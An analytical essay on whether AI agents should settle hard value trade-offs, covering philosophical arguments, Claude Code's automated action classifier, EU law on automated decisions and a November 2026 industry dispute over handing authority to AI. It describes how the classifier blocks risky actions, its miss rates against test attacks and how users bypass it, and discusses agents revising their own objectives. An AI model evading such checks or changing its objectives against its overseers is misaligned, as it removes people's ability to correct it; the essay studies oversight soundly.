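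According to Wang, no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives the way people change their desires. Some systems can adjust their own reward models to a limited extent, but through learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang relies on expert opinion and does not try to prove that no exception exists.

This is harder to judge with a language model. If the committee's agent wrote three pages of arguments, concluded that the teacher was the better choice and stored that conclusion for next year, its later recommendations would change. Wang would probably reply that the model was playing the part of a decision-maker. But an observer would find it difficult to tell a real change of objectives from a good imitation, and the committee would receive the changed recommendations in either case.

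Laitinen and Sahlgren reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Chang thinks people can create reasons by making commitments. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare these commitments to promises and contracts, and argue that robots have neither a will to exercise nor the kind of personal autonomy that others should respect. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but this gives nobody a new reason. Their argument matters only to people who accept that commitment can create reasons. Someone who thinks the committee simply picks the teacher will see less difference between its pick and the robot's.

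Wang gives three reasons to be cautious about such systems, even if engineers could build them. A system that can revise its objectives may end up with ones that conflict with people's. People may also want to decide some trade-offs themselves, however capable the system is. And decisions that are already hard to explain would become harder to explain if the objectives behind them kept changing.

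Developers could limit the danger by letting a system revise its objectives only within fixed bounds, although Wang warns that this may differ very little from full autonomy. In the earlier example, the agent could only choose a weight for research between 0.4 and 0.6, so a reasonable committee could have made any of its recommendations. But if hundreds of universities used the same model and it settled on 0.45, they would all lean towards teachers. Random picks would not tilt a whole profession like this, and committees that decided for themselves would probably lean in different directions.

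Wang reaches no verdict on whether a system should resolve hard choices itself. His main reason in favour is that asking may sometimes be impractical when a random pick would be inappropriate. He adds that if an AI agent could ever be accountable for a hard choice, it would have to resolve the choice rather than pick at random, though he calls this "a big 'if'". He also thinks people may distrust an agent that never finds anything hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he chose without difficulty.

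The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks because Wang's list of responses leaves out settling the trade-off in advance. A car has no time to ask someone, and the decision may be too serious for a coin toss, but regulators can still decide beforehand how to weigh the competing goals. An agent would need to form its own preference only if it couldn't ask and nobody had foreseen the trade-off. For example, a rescue robot that has lost radio contact might have to choose between two trapped groups. Even then, many people would accept a lottery, so the case for building machines that revise their own values is weak.

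### Structure and stakes

In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) rejects two rules for which decisions people should delegate. The first is based on stakes, so a system could choose someone's toothpaste but not their spouse. He objects that people already let software make high-stakes decisions when it trades stocks, assesses loans and drives cars. The second rule would let a system make impersonal decisions but not personal ones. He argues that if there were a correct answer to which job suits someone best, it would be absurd to ignore it because the decision is personal. And an impersonal question may have no correct answer, such as whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

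He concludes that whether a system should decide depends on the structure of the choice. When one option is better, a person looks for it like a detective, and a machine may do this well. In a hard choice there is no better option to find, and "we are not detectives but authors". A person who delegates the choice between music and accountancy loses the chance to decide what kind of life to lead.

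Kozlovski is right that better prediction cannot resolve a hard choice, but whether to delegate one depends on more than its structure. Two of his own examples count against him because they can involve hard choices that software makes every day: a car has to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, and a lender has to choose between definitions of fairness. Lisbon and Barcelona may be as incommensurable as music and accountancy, but a traveller loses little by letting an agent choose the city. When an agent cannot find a best answer because the choice is hard, whether a person should decide instead depends partly on the stakes and the time available.

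His argument also applies best to choices about a person's own life, and deciding which stranger gets a liver isn't one of them. People have a different reason to keep control of that decision, which is that patients can hold a public body to account for its rule.

### How Claude Code stopped asking by default

Developers have moved towards having systems ask for approval less often. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It cited the study in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. At that time, organisations on Enterprise plans could still choose for themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default as well. In October, it announced that most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow.

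A classifier now reviews each action before Claude takes it and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending passwords to an outsider. To take one of those actions, the user has to switch to another mode or run the command themselves.

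Anthropic reports fewer harmful actions with the automated check than with manual approval. In sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, it looked for serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model rated the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In separate tests with invented attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

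The check covers danger and actions the user did not agree to, but not hard choices. If the committee's agent drafted a letter recommending the teacher, the draft would do no damage, so the classifier should let it through. An approval prompt would be little better, since it would only ask the committee whether the agent could save the file. In either mode, the agent has to notice that the choice is hard and ask about it.

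The general rules developers publish for their models give some guidance on when to ask. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks. It tells Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

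OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late 2025 versions, tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. For long tasks, it says the model and the user should agree on a scope that covers acceptable side effects, how to resolve known trade-offs, and when the model must stop for approval. Agreeing on how to resolve known trade-offs amounts to settling hard choices in advance. The spec doesn't give the model a test for telling a hard choice from a missing preference.

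### Where the law requires a person

European Union law limits how far an employer can leave a hard choice to a machine. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A university would need one of these exceptions to let an agent reject applicants by itself, whether the agent used a score or a coin toss.

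A system may still be making the decision even if a person approves the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes the same problem in recruitment, where a recruiter approves the final choice but software has already ranked the applicants and decided whom the recruiter sees first. If the committee's agent passes on only the strongest researchers, the members never get to choose between research and teaching.

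Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that help select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act originally required this from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools.

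Neither article requires a system to recognise hard choices or to ask a person to decide each one. An employer could comply with Article 14 by having a trained employee supervise an agent that uses a fixed formula to weigh research against teaching. The law makes it more likely that someone can correct the agent, but that person still has to notice that using the formula settles a question the committee hadn't decided.

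### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies have publicly argued about a broader version of this question. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

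The report also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

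Rival executives argued the opposite without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and at another event called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made a related argument in an October lecture, later adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which states his own views rather than OpenAI's. He said that people in the industry largely expect AI to take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

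Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, Newsweek, 2026) quotes the post, in which he wrote that society should never give up self-determination or legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said the reporting had blurred the two. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that the post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

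Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The May 2026 tests of commercial coding agents give this some support, though only on asking questions. OpenAI's Codex seldom asked questions under its normal settings, but Anthropic's Claude Code seldom did either.

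The comparison with self-driving cars supports letting a system decide when people agree on what counts as a better result, such as fewer deaths. It does not show how a car should divide the remaining risk between its passengers and everyone else. Distinguishing between governing and completing a task does not settle such hard choices either, because a task can contain them. For example, an agent that handles all the hiring for a university post is not governing anyone, but it must still decide how much weight to give teaching.
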